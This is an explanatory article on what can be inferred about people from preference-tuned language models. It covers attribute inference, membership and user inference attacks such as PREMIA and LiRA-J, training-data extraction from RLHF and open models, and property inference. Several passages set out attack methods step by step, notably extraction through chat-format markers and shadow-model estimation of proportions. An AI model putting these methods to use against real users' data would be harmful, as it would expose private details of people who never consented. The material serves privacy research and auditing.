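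When participants saw one answer from each of the four models, they picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the generic model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. Using pooled ratings therefore achieved about two-thirds of the personalized model's lead over the generic model. The difference between the personalized and pooled models was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

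These people had all contributed to the pool, so the models were not being tested on entirely new people, although each person was only one of 1,500 contributors. Both tuned models also wrote longer answers, which participants liked. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's lead over the generic one, while the personalized model kept a significant lead. Some of what the pooled ratings captured may therefore have been a common preference for longer answers. Even that would help predict the preferences of people who never rated anything.

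These predictions may also stay accurate over time. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences.

### More raters or more choices per rater

A company that wants to predict strangers' choices could ask a few raters for a lot of feedback or many raters for a little. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, each judge n pairs. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is just a small probability), the gap is at most

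$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

V_within is how much the model's error varies, on average, across one person's choices. V_between is how much its average error varies across people. Adding raters shrinks the whole expression, while adding choices per rater shrinks only the V_within term.

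Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1, both variances are 0.05 and δ is 0.05. With 100 raters who make 10 choices each, the bound is 0.077. Unlimited choices from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.074, while 1,000 raters making one choice each would lower it to 0.028.

Collecting a few judgements from each of many people therefore reveals the most about people outside the dataset. A thumbs-up button collects data this way, although the people who press it are not a random sample. Each user gives only one or two judgements, which seems harmless, but the company learns more about everyone else than it would by studying a few volunteers closely.

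### From tastes to traits

The same resemblance between people can also reveal traits they haven't disclosed. Attribute inference means working out such a trait, such as gender, from a person's other data. Researchers have mostly studied it in recommender systems, which suggest films or music. A recommender learns an embedding for each user from what they have watched or played, and it places users with similar habits close together. If some users have stated their gender, an attacker can train a classifier to predict gender from embeddings and then run it on users who kept theirs private.

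Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025, *RAID*) attacked three types of recommender in this way. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each group. On a site where 70% of users are men, a program that always predicts "man" is right 70% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Data | Trait | Balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | Gender, two groups | 70–75% | 50% |
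| MovieLens (film ratings) | Age, three groups | 57–62% | 33% |
| LFM-2B (music listening) | Gender, two groups | 62–68% | 50% |
| LFM-2B (music listening) | Age, three groups | 33–34% | 33% |

The recommenders in these tests used only which items a person had rated or played, not how much the person liked them. If that carries over to chatbots, the questions a user asks could reveal more about the user than the answers they prefer. A personalized reward model's weights w_u resemble a recommender's user embedding, and a company could run the same attack on them, though none of the studies discussed here did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the attack would probably fail to predict gender, because Eldagla and colleagues found no reproducible individual signal in the personal terms.

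Feng and colleagues also built a defence that rearranges the embeddings during training until men's and women's look alike. It cut the gender attack to 50% on both datasets in the table. But the method requires each user's gender, so a company would have to collect that information to hide it.

When a trait is rare, a classifier with 75% accuracy can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 2% of users have a certain illness, and a classifier correctly flags 75% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 150 who are ill and 2,450 who are not, so fewer than 6% of the flags are right. The flags would be nearly worthless as a diagnosis, but an insurer or advertiser might still use them, because the flagged users are about three times as likely to be ill as the average user.

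### People who shared nothing

The users in these experiments had rated some films, but older research on social networks made predictions about people from their friends' data alone. Friends tend to share a school, a religion or a political outlook, so a person's missing profile details are often easy to infer from their friends' profiles. In *You Are Who You Know* (2010), Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues found that they could infer some attributes of Facebook users with high accuracy when as few as 20% of users had revealed them.

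David Garcia's *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks* (2017) extended the idea to people with no account. Using historical data from Friendster, a defunct social network, Garcia found that members' data could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other.

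Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated an upper limit for this sort of prediction in *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019). They measured how much information Twitter users' posts contain about what a friend will write next. In principle, a person's contacts alone could provide 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting that person's words, and posts from eight or nine contacts were about as informative as the person's own past posts. The limit applies to an ideal predictor of words, and doesn't show that any existing system can infer a trait such as religion from nine friends' posts.

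A chatbot company usually has no list of who knows whom, so the Facebook and Friendster results are hard to apply directly. But it does have conversations in which users describe their relatives, as the user did with the sister. If the company could tell which account belonged to her brother, it could make a guess about his health from family ties, even if his tastes resembled no one else's.

### The tyranny of the minority

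Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum drew a general argument from such cases in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). When some people disclose a sensitive fact about themselves, an analyst can find which ordinary, visible behaviour goes with it, then infer the same fact about everyone else who behaves that way, even those who would not have disclosed it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who disclose determine what can be learned about the rest.

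Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that a statistician at the American retailer Target had studied the purchases of women who signed up for its baby registry and so had told the company when they were due. About 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain supplements, together helped predict pregnancy. Target could then give a pregnancy score to other shoppers, including women who had told nobody they were pregnant.

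Whether a minority's disclosures are enough to predict a trait in other users depends more on how many people disclose it than on their share of all users. Feng and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the users, which on MovieLens is about 4,800 people. The same number would be about 0.005% of a service with 100 million users. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, cite a 2012 study, *BlurMe*, that inferred gender from ratings using only a small set of users who had disclosed their gender. Large services could find enough volunteers for most common traits even if nearly everyone declined.

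The argument works only if the analyst can observe something about the person, which rules out anyone who neither shops at Target nor appears in anyone else's data. The volunteers also have to resemble the people who don't disclose the trait. If women who join a baby registry shop differently from other pregnant women, the score will miss many of those other women. Above all, the visible behaviour has to be a good guide to the hidden trait, which it sometimes isn't.

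### When the guesses fail

The attack that recovered gender from embeddings of the LFM-2B listening data recovered almost nothing about age. In written posts, authors' traits can be weakly related to how a model treats them. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which of 10,000 Twitter posts to recommend. The posts' 1,000 authors had reported nine traits in a survey, including age, income and religiosity. When the models saw only the text, political ideology was the trait most closely related to their choices, but it explained on average just 0.4% of the variation in which posts they picked.

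Even so, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and over, although they weren't given anyone's age. This is probably partly because the models favoured news and social issues, which made up 15% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by authors over 64. Some younger people also write about the news, so one such post doesn't reveal its author's age, but a system that favours the topic will still treat age groups differently on average.

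The reverse inference, from traits to ratings, tends to be weak. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier found that traits such as age, gender and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements in existing datasets on subjective questions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues similarly found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) that telling a model about raters' demographic groups did not significantly improve its predictions of what each rater would find toxic. In PRISM-X, chatbots given only a demographic description of the participant earned an average rating of 52 out of 100, against 65 for the one tuned on the participant's own ratings. Part of that gap arose because the prompted chatbots gave shorter answers.

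Small differences add up over many choices, so these findings can be consistent with the 75% accuracy for gender on MovieLens. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer a certain kind of answer. Gender then explains only 1% of the variation in any one choice, and an observer who sees one choice can guess gender correctly 55% of the time. With 10 independent choices like this, a simple majority count is right about 62% of the time, and with 100, about 84%. Real choices overlap in what they reveal, so actual accuracy would rise more slowly.

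MovieLens has an average of 165 ratings per user, while Lee and colleagues count fewer than six conversations per participant in PRISM. The failure to find much individual signal in today's public preference datasets is therefore weak evidence that a company with years of someone's chats would also find little. It is better evidence about occasional users, for whom a company has only a few recorded choices.

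A model can predict a group's overall preferences well and still predict an individual's poorly. In another part of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, by then an old model, play each participant, using the person's demographic details and written statements of values and preferences. They showed it the four conversations that the participant had ranked. Across all participants, the strength of preference it implied for each chatbot correlated at 0.99 with the real one. But it named the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, where chance was 25%. Even the participants' own ratings, taken in the same sitting, matched their stated favourite only 69% of the time.

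## What can an outsider recover about particular people from a trained model?

A company can predict a newcomer's tastes because it holds other people's ratings. An outsider usually has only the finished model and must infer what was in the training data from the model's behaviour. Researchers have built attacks that can show whether the data included a certain record or a certain person's writing, and sometimes what the text said. A different kind of attack estimates facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients in it. The worry for the sister with Huntington's disease is that millions of people can question a model the company tuned on her sibling's conversation, even if the conversation itself never leaves the company's servers.

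### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer usually reveals little new about the sister, because her diagnosis is already in the record. It would reveal much more if membership in the dataset were itself sensitive. If a hospital tuned a chatbot only on conversations with families affected by Huntington's, confirming that a record was in the data would reveal that the disease affects that family, even if the record was about car insurance. Membership tests also show whether a model has retained anything about individual records.

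Training on a text makes a model more likely to produce it. A high probability isn't proof, though, because models also give high probabilities to stock phrases. Attackers therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the record. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, adapted this comparison to preference data in an attack called PREMIA:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \Delta\rho = \rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)$$

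The prompt is x, the chosen answer is y_c and the rejected answer is y_r. The tuned model is π, and π_ref is usually the same model before preference tuning. Suppose tuning on the user's record made answer B ten times more likely and answer A ten times less likely. Then Δρ is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. For a similar question outside the training data, tuning might only double the probability of the preferred answer and halve that of the other, which gives 1.5. An attacker who sets a threshold between the two values would classify both records correctly. The attack suits DPO because DPO's penalty falls as the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

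Small changes compound over a long answer. If tuning makes each of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 7 times as likely. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) applies PREMIA's idea to a small Gemma model and averages the log-probabilities over tokens, which keeps long answers from dominating the score.

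The attacker needs to know the probability each model assigns to a given answer. Anyone can calculate this for a model with downloadable weights, but a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide it. The reference model can be a rough match. PREMIA lost little accuracy against the seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA with the three-billion version as the reference.

### Why DPO leaks more than RLHF

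Feng, Kasa and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They expected DPO to leak more because it trains the language model directly on answer B, while in RLHF the wording of B can affect that model only through the reward model's scores.

They also give a mathematical argument that bounds how far each method can fall short of the best possible reward. On the training data, DPO's bound depends only on errors in the estimated reward, while PPO's also includes an error from having a limited sample of prompts. On new data, PPO's bound has the same form, but DPO's gains two terms, one for the limited sample of prompts and one for the limited sample of answers. A method that does better on its training data than on new data is overfitting, and membership inference exploits that difference. The argument is suggestive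 at best, because a method can have a higher bound on its error without making larger errors. It also leaves out the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original.

The experiments are stronger evidence. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. These are PREMIA's results for whole preference pairs:

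| Model | Task | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Film reviews | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

PREMIA did better when it used both the chosen and rejected answers. On Stack Exchange, it scored 0.80 using only Mistral's chosen answers, while general-purpose tests on the same answers scored between 0.54 and 0.60. The PPO model also earned a higher average reward than the DPO model, so the developer could choose PPO, which leaks less, without lowering the average reward.

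The film reviews leaked much less because the task was easy. The preferred text was always the more positive one, and Mistral could pick it over 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. A model that has learned a simple rule can fit the data with little memorization of particular examples. Family dilemmas have no such rule, so a record like the user's may leak more, as the Stack Exchange data did. But neither dataset contains private conversations, and the Stack Exchange preferences come from public votes.

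*From Representation to Readout* (2026) found, using a Qwen2 model and a set of maths problems, that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left a far stronger trace of the reference solutions than reinforcement learning did. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on the final answer, not the written solution, so the result supports the idea that a model retains mainly the text that training pushes it to produce.

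### A null result on real chats

PREMIA's best figure does not show that outsiders can generally detect a tuned chatbot's preference data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. Some of its preference data comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations in which other researchers found mentions of girlfriends, parents and students. The tests averaged an AUROC of 0.50 on those preference records, no better than guessing, and 0.60 on WildChat conversations that OLMo's developers had used for supervised fine-tuning.

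Shi and colleagues matched the vocabulary of the training records to that of the other records, and checked that a classifier without access to the model could not tell the two groups apart. Without such matching, a test that seems to detect training may only be detecting a difference in topic or date. When the team dropped the matching, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, in no consistent direction.

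PREMIA's experiments lacked this control, since the training and comparison records came from separate ready-made portions of the Stack Exchange data. A difference in content alone would probably have raised the attack's score on every model. But the attack scored only 0.52 on the PPO model and 0.55 on one with supervised fine-tuning alone, so most of the 0.93 probably comes from DPO.

The 18 tests were designed for single texts and did not include PREMIA. A pair can be detectable from the difference between its two answers even when neither answer stands out. OLMo's developers released the version of the model from before preference tuning, so someone could run PREMIA on the WildChat pairs to see whether it also works on real chats.

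### Training models with and without the record

A single reference model can't show how much a particular record would have changed the score. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) instead trains many extra models, half with the record and half without it. As *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) explains, the attacker fits a bell curve to the scores from each half, then calculates which curve better accounts for the attacked model's score.

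Suppose the user's record scores 2 on average in models that trained on it and 1 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the record scores 1.8 in the company's model, that result is about 3.3 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. How convincing this is depends on how many of the attacker's candidates were in the training data. If only 1% were, a ratio of 3.3 raises the probability for this record from 1% to about 3%.

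*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (ICLR 2026) adapts the LiRA attack to preference pairs. Using this version, LiRA-J, the paper finds privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families and compares the most common tuning methods. It also examines how the risk is affected by regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

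*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier studies overstated the effectiveness of the original LiRA. When models were well regularized and a realistic share of the candidate records came from the training data, far fewer of the records LiRA flagged were training records. Its scores still ranked records usefully by risk. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the attack can work on pre-trained language models, but with limited success under typical training conditions.

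An outsider would also need data similar to the company's and enough computing power to train many models. The company has both, so LiRA-J is more practical for a company auditing its own model before release than for an outsider spying on users.

### Was this person's writing in the training data?

An attacker who lacks the record may still have other things the same person wrote. In *user inference*, the attacker uses these to test whether any of that person's writing was in the training data. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, take m fresh samples of someone's writing and average how much likelier each became after fine-tuning:

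$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

A model trained on someone's emails also gets better at predicting that person's other emails, because the style, subjects and sign-offs recur. A high average therefore suggests that the person's writing was in the data. As with PREMIA, the attacker needs text probabilities from both the tuned model and a reference model.

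Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model, on text from some users and left out other users for comparison. They also gave the attacker a tenth of each user's text, which they had kept out of the model's training data.

| Data | "Users" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 0.56 |

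An attacker with a single email could detect senders in the Enron data with an AUROC of 0.73. These senders were easy to detect because each supplied a large share of the training data and because emails contain names and addresses. Some of those names belong to recipients, so other people's details can help an attacker detect the sender.

Even the 0.88 does not mean an attacker could reliably pick out participants. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the training data, the attack caught 4.4% of those inside it. When it was set to wrongly flag 5%, the attack caught 28%. These percentages come from an experiment with only 136 senders.

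A distinctive habit raises the risk. Inserting the same ten-token phrase into all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. Limiting how much each person contributes lowers the risk. For news sites with an inserted phrase, the AUROC fell from 0.77 with 100 training documents per site to almost 0.5 with five. Someone who occasionally rates a reply is therefore likely to be at less risk than a paid annotator who writes hundreds of prompts.

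The figures may also be too high for preference data in general, because Kandpal and colleagues trained the model to reproduce people's own text. In DPO and RLHF, the user's words are mostly in the prompt, and training changes how the model answers the prompt without directly teaching it to reproduce it. The original figures are more relevant if a company also fine-tunes on whole conversations.

User inference could in principle expose someone who has never used a chatbot. If a user pastes a colleague's emails into a chat and the company trains on them, an attacker who has other emails by the colleague might detect the colleague's writing style in the model. The attack would not work on the sister, because she wrote nothing in the conversation.

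### What did the text say?

An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce its training data. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) traced how this can happen at each stage of RLHF. They used models that finish a programmer's code, mainly a small version of Google's Gemini, and 6,554 synthetic Python programs that they could add to the training data at a chosen stage.

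Nearly half the programs opened a file. In 1,489 of these, the team replaced the file path with one that resembled personal information, such as a path to a folder named after an invented person, Megan Collins. They used 100 such paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. They then gave the model the beginning of a program and checked whether it continued with the original text, allowing for differences of up to 10%. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a match as memorized only if a control model that had not trained on the programs failed to produce it.

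| How the developers used the programs | Ordinary code memorized | Name-like file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model training, followed by RLHF | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The direct preference method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Sending preference data through a reward model reduced memorization of ordinary code about twentyfold compared with IPO. For the name-like paths, the difference was tiny because IPO hardly reproduced them either. Pappu and colleagues used Gemma models for IPO and a Gemini model for RLHF, so the comparison is imperfect. They repeated the RLHF tests with larger models and ordinary language, and again found few traces of the reward model's training data.

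The model memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them. But reinforcement learning does not necessarily erase what a model memorized earlier. A model fine-tuned on the programs reproduced 54.8% of the name-like paths before RLHF. The figure was still 54.8% after RLHF with a strong penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and 12.6% with the weakest penalty. If a company used a rated conversation for ordinary fine-tuning as well as for its reward model, RLHF could leave much of the memorized text in place.

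In each of these tests, the attacker starts with the real opening of a record. Someone who knew only that the sister was a teacher would have a harder task.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require the opening of any training record. Developers format conversations with special markers that models typically first see in the later stages of training. When the researchers had open models write freely in that format, the output often closely resembled data from those stages. They generated one million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and compared them with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning.

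Their results depend heavily on what counts as a match. Comparing letters and words suggested almost no memorization. The team then used embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, and estimated that the first method had missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data. In one case, the model wrote a maths question with the same calculation and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options. The two questions scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning and 0.70 for similarity of wording.

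That measure suits the team's purpose of finding out whether a competitor could copy valuable training data. The team trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted samples, and it came close to the original on several benchmarks, although it was much worse at following precise instructions. But similarity of meaning is a poor measure of privacy loss. A maths question is just as useful with different wrong options, whereas a phone number with two different digits belongs to someone else. If a model wrote about a 38-year-old nurse whose sister has Huntington's, the text might count as a close match to the user's prompt without revealing anything true about her.

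Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths and reasoning problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The training objective does not reward a model for repeating questions, so the result surprised Barbero and colleagues, who could not explain it. The result is compatible with Pappu's rate of under 0.5%, because a small rate can still yield many examples when an attacker generates 100,000 samples.

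Barbero and colleagues did not try to recover OLMo's 378,000 preference pairs. The attack also requires control over the markers, which open models allow but commercial chatbots normally don't. The team thinks an attacker might be able to imitate the markers in a closed model, but did not test this.

### A person spread over many records

A woman may appear in several people's conversations with a model. Her sibling might ask about her diagnosis, her mother about her medication, and a colleague about covering her lessons. A membership test checks whether one of these conversations was in the training data, and user inference checks whether one author's writing was. Neither measures how much the model has retained about her from all the conversations combined.

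A test that barely works on one record could do better on several. Suppose that training on a record raises its score by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. If the records were independent evidence, averaging the scores of 15 records about the sister would raise the AUROC to 0.71, and averaging 50 would raise it to 0.84. Real gains are likely to be smaller. In Kandpal and colleagues' news data, the AUROC was 0.62 with one document and 0.68 with 50, whereas the same calculation predicts about 0.98 for 50. An attacker with 15 records about the sister would also already know most of what there was to find.

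A more realistic attacker knows one thing about her and wants to learn another. *Fragments to Facts*, by Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, studies this situation in language models fine-tuned on sensitive data. They ask, for example, when someone who knows that a patient has high blood pressure could use the model to learn that the patient also has osteoarthritis. Their attacker doesn't need the full record or its opening words, so the study is closer to the sister's case than a standard membership test is.

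A model could name her disease correctly without having memorized anything about her. If the attacker mentions a 38-year-old teacher who fears that her brother has inherited the same incurable brain disorder, almost any good language model could suggest Huntington's. To measure how much the conversations that mention her revealed, researchers would have to train one model with all of them and another with none, then ask both about her. Removing only her sibling's chats would leave her mother's and her colleague's in the second model's training data, which would make the leak look smaller than it is.

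Pappu and colleagues' experiment with file paths comes closest to testing what an outsider could recover about a particular person, because the same invented person's name appeared in about 15 different programs. Direct fine-tuning reproduced the right path half the time, and RLHF never did. But the team tested only whether the model could complete a particular program, so the results don't show what it would disclose about the invented Megan Collins to someone who had only her name.

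None of these studies recovered a real mentioned person's details from a model tuned on preference data, and none measured the combined effect of all the records about one person. The experiments so far don't show whether the sister's diagnosis would be safe from every attack described here, or whether a persistent acquaintance could get it from a model trained on several conversations about her.

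### Attacks on the reward model itself

In RLHF, the reward model learns most directly from people's choices, but there seems to be no published privacy attack on one. PREMIA and LiRA-J test the tuned language model. Privacy research on reward models has concentrated on defences. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) aims to hide individual raters' choices, and *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to limit the influence of any single prompt and its answers. For DPO, Jiang and colleagues designed a training method that limits how much an attacker can learn about which answer a rater chose when the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers.

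Pappu and colleagues came closest to finding a leak from a reward model in a check they ran before their main experiment. Reward models trained on the Python programs scored those with name-like paths high and the rest low, while a reward model not trained on them gave both groups similar scores. An outsider with access to the scores could therefore have told these models apart.

This result is weaker than detecting a record. All the high-scoring programs contained a name-like path, so a reward model could have learned to score such paths highly in general without memorizing any particular program. Testing new programs with the same kind of path would have distinguished between these explanations, but the check used only programs from the training data.

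A typical reward model outputs a number, so an attacker couldn't have it write out the sister's diagnosis. But membership inference needs only numbers. An attacker could compare the gap between two answers' scores with the gap in a reference reward model, much as PREMIA compares probabilities. Suppose B scores 3 points higher than the user's other answer in the company's reward model and 1 point higher in the reference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance of choosing B is 95% in the company's model and 73% in the reference. Across many records, differences like this might reveal which ones were in the training data.

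Companies rarely let outsiders query the reward models behind their chatbots, which protects those models for now. But developers publish many other reward models, including Skywork's. A researcher could train one on half of a public preference dataset and test whether its scores distinguish that half from the other. If they did, a company that chose RLHF over DPO to protect its users would have to guard the reward model as carefully as the ratings.

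## What can an outsider learn about a group from a model trained on its members' data?

Property inference is an attack that estimates a proportion in a model's training data, such as the share of women or the share of conversations about depression. It doesn't depend on any particular record. Suppose the sister's conversation is one of 6,500 that a clinic uses to tune a chatbot. Deleting it would change any proportion by at most about 0.015 percentage points, so an attacker could estimate the share of patients who have Huntington's disease almost equally well without it.

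### A leak about a record and a leak about a group

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, describe the difference as a game. In membership inference, the attacker has to tell a model trained with a certain record from one trained without it. In property inference, a trainer secretly picks one of two populations, say one with 30% women and one with 70%, then draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The attacker examines the model and guesses which population the data came from. The attacker's advantage is

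$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr(\text{guess 70\%} \mid \text{truth 70\%}) - \Pr(\text{guess 70\%} \mid \text{truth 30\%})\right|$$

If an attacker guesses "70%" for nine in ten models from the second population and for two in ten from the first, the attacker's advantage is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0 for random guessing.

A leak about a group usually reveals little about any one member. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a mental disorder, an outsider who knows that someone is a patient there can only infer that the person has about a 5% chance of having one. But if the proportion is 98%, the outsider learns almost as much as the person's medical record would show.

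Safeguards against the two leaks also differ. Suri and Evans say that differential privacy does not stop property inference, because hiding each individual's contribution does not hide a pattern that thousands of people share. They also point out that property inference is hard to distinguish from the normal purpose of machine learning, which is to capture statistical patterns.

### Two ways to estimate a proportion

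Researchers first developed these attacks for simpler models, such as image classifiers. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, extended them to language models with a benchmark called PropInfer. They fine-tuned three open models on ChatDoctor, a dataset in which patients describe their symptoms and doctors reply. They trained some versions to reproduce the whole dialogue and others to reproduce only the doctor's reply.

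For the gender test, the team built training sets of 6,500 dialogues in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. For the diagnosis test, they used 50,000 dialogues, of which 5.1% were about mental disorders, 12.7% about digestive disorders and 10.6% about childbirth, a category that includes pregnancy and infertility.

The generation attack requires only the ability to send prompts. The attacker asks the model to continue an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and the model writes a message from an invented patient. Huang and colleagues collected 2,000 texts for each of three openings and had GPT-4o label each one. If 5,000 of the 6,000 texts make the patient's gender clear and 3,500 of those describe women, the attacker estimates that about 70% of the patients in the training data are women.

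The word-frequency attack requires much more. The attacker must know the original model, the tuning method and the size of the training set, and must have similar dialogues to work with. The attack then has four steps:

1. Build datasets with known shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and fine-tune a "shadow" model on each. The team trained five or six for each of seven shares.
2. Have every shadow model write a large number of texts, and record how often each word appears.
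3. Select the words that best track the share of women, and train a small prediction program to turn their frequencies into a percentage.
4. Measure the same words in the target model's texts and read off the estimate.

Fine-tuning the shadow models would take roughly two to five days on two graphics processors, so computing time isn't much of an obstacle. Access to suitable data is a bigger one. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knew everything about how the target was trained, and the word-frequency attack still assumes much of that knowledge.

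The words that help reveal the patients' gender depend on what the model was trained to write. For Llama 1 models trained on whole dialogues, they included "his", "her" and "female". For those trained only on doctors' replies, they included "ovaries" and "spotting", so medical advice can reveal gender even when the model was never trained to write the patients' messages.

### How close did the estimates come?

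The table gives the average error for gender, in percentage points, across the 30%, 50% and 70% datasets. An attacker who always guessed 50% would be off by about 13 points on average.

| Original model | Training text | Generation attack | Word-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Whole dialogue | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | Whole dialogue | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | Whole dialogue | 1.1 | 3.9 |
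| Llama 1 | Doctor's reply | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | Doctor's reply | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | Doctor's reply | 14.5 | 8.8 |

When the model was trained on whole dialogues, the generation attack needed fewer texts to perform best. For Llama 3, 500 texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points.

When the model had learned only the replies, the generation attack was less accurate than always answering 50%. Its estimates mostly reflected how often the model wrote about female patients before fine-tuning, which was 64% of the time for Llama 1. On the datasets with 30% women, the attack was off by 37 points, so it must have estimated about 67%.

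The word-frequency attack did better here, but on Pythia it was no more accurate than a constant guess. It also depended on knowing the original model. When the team attacked Llama 1 with shadow models built from Llama 3, the error was about 20 points on both the 30% and 70% datasets, the same as always answering 50%. The mismatch between models made little difference with whole dialogues.

For diagnoses, the team tested only attacks that need no extra data. The next table gives the range of the generation attack's errors across the three models, in percentage points. The "before fine-tuning" column gives the errors from the same procedure on models that had never been tuned on the dialogues.

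| Diagnosis | True share | Before fine-tuning | Doctor's reply | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 1.8–3.5 | 1.4–2.6 | 0.6–1.9 |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 4.2–9.6 | 1.8–3.9 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 9.9–10.3 | 7.6–8.0 | 4.6–7.0 |

Training on the doctors' replies alone revealed more about diagnoses than about gender, probably because doctors discuss the illness in them. The results for mental disorders are weaker than they look, because Pythia's error was about 1.8 points both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore gave the attack almost no additional information.

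The attack did badly on childbirth because the original models rarely wrote about it. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training discouraged the subject. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 1 and Pythia had none and still mentioned childbirth about as rarely as Llama 3 did.

These errors limit what the attack can reveal about rare conditions. An error of 1 percentage point is small for digestive disorders, but it would hide the difference between a clinic where 0.1% of patients have Huntington's and one where 1% do. More prompts would help little, because with 6,000 texts, chance typically shifts an estimate of 5% by only about 0.3 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the model.

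PropInfer did not use preference data. DPO, like training on doctors' replies, mainly teaches the model how to answer. Facts that appear only in users' questions may therefore be hard to estimate from a DPO-tuned model, while facts that shape the preferred answers could be easier.

### Hiding a proportion with more training

A clinic that wants to keep a proportion in its data secret can balance the dataset before training. Suri and colleagues found that this kind of resampling can be highly effective, while defences based on noise appeared not to work. But balancing can mean discarding data, and it can't protect a model that has already been trained.

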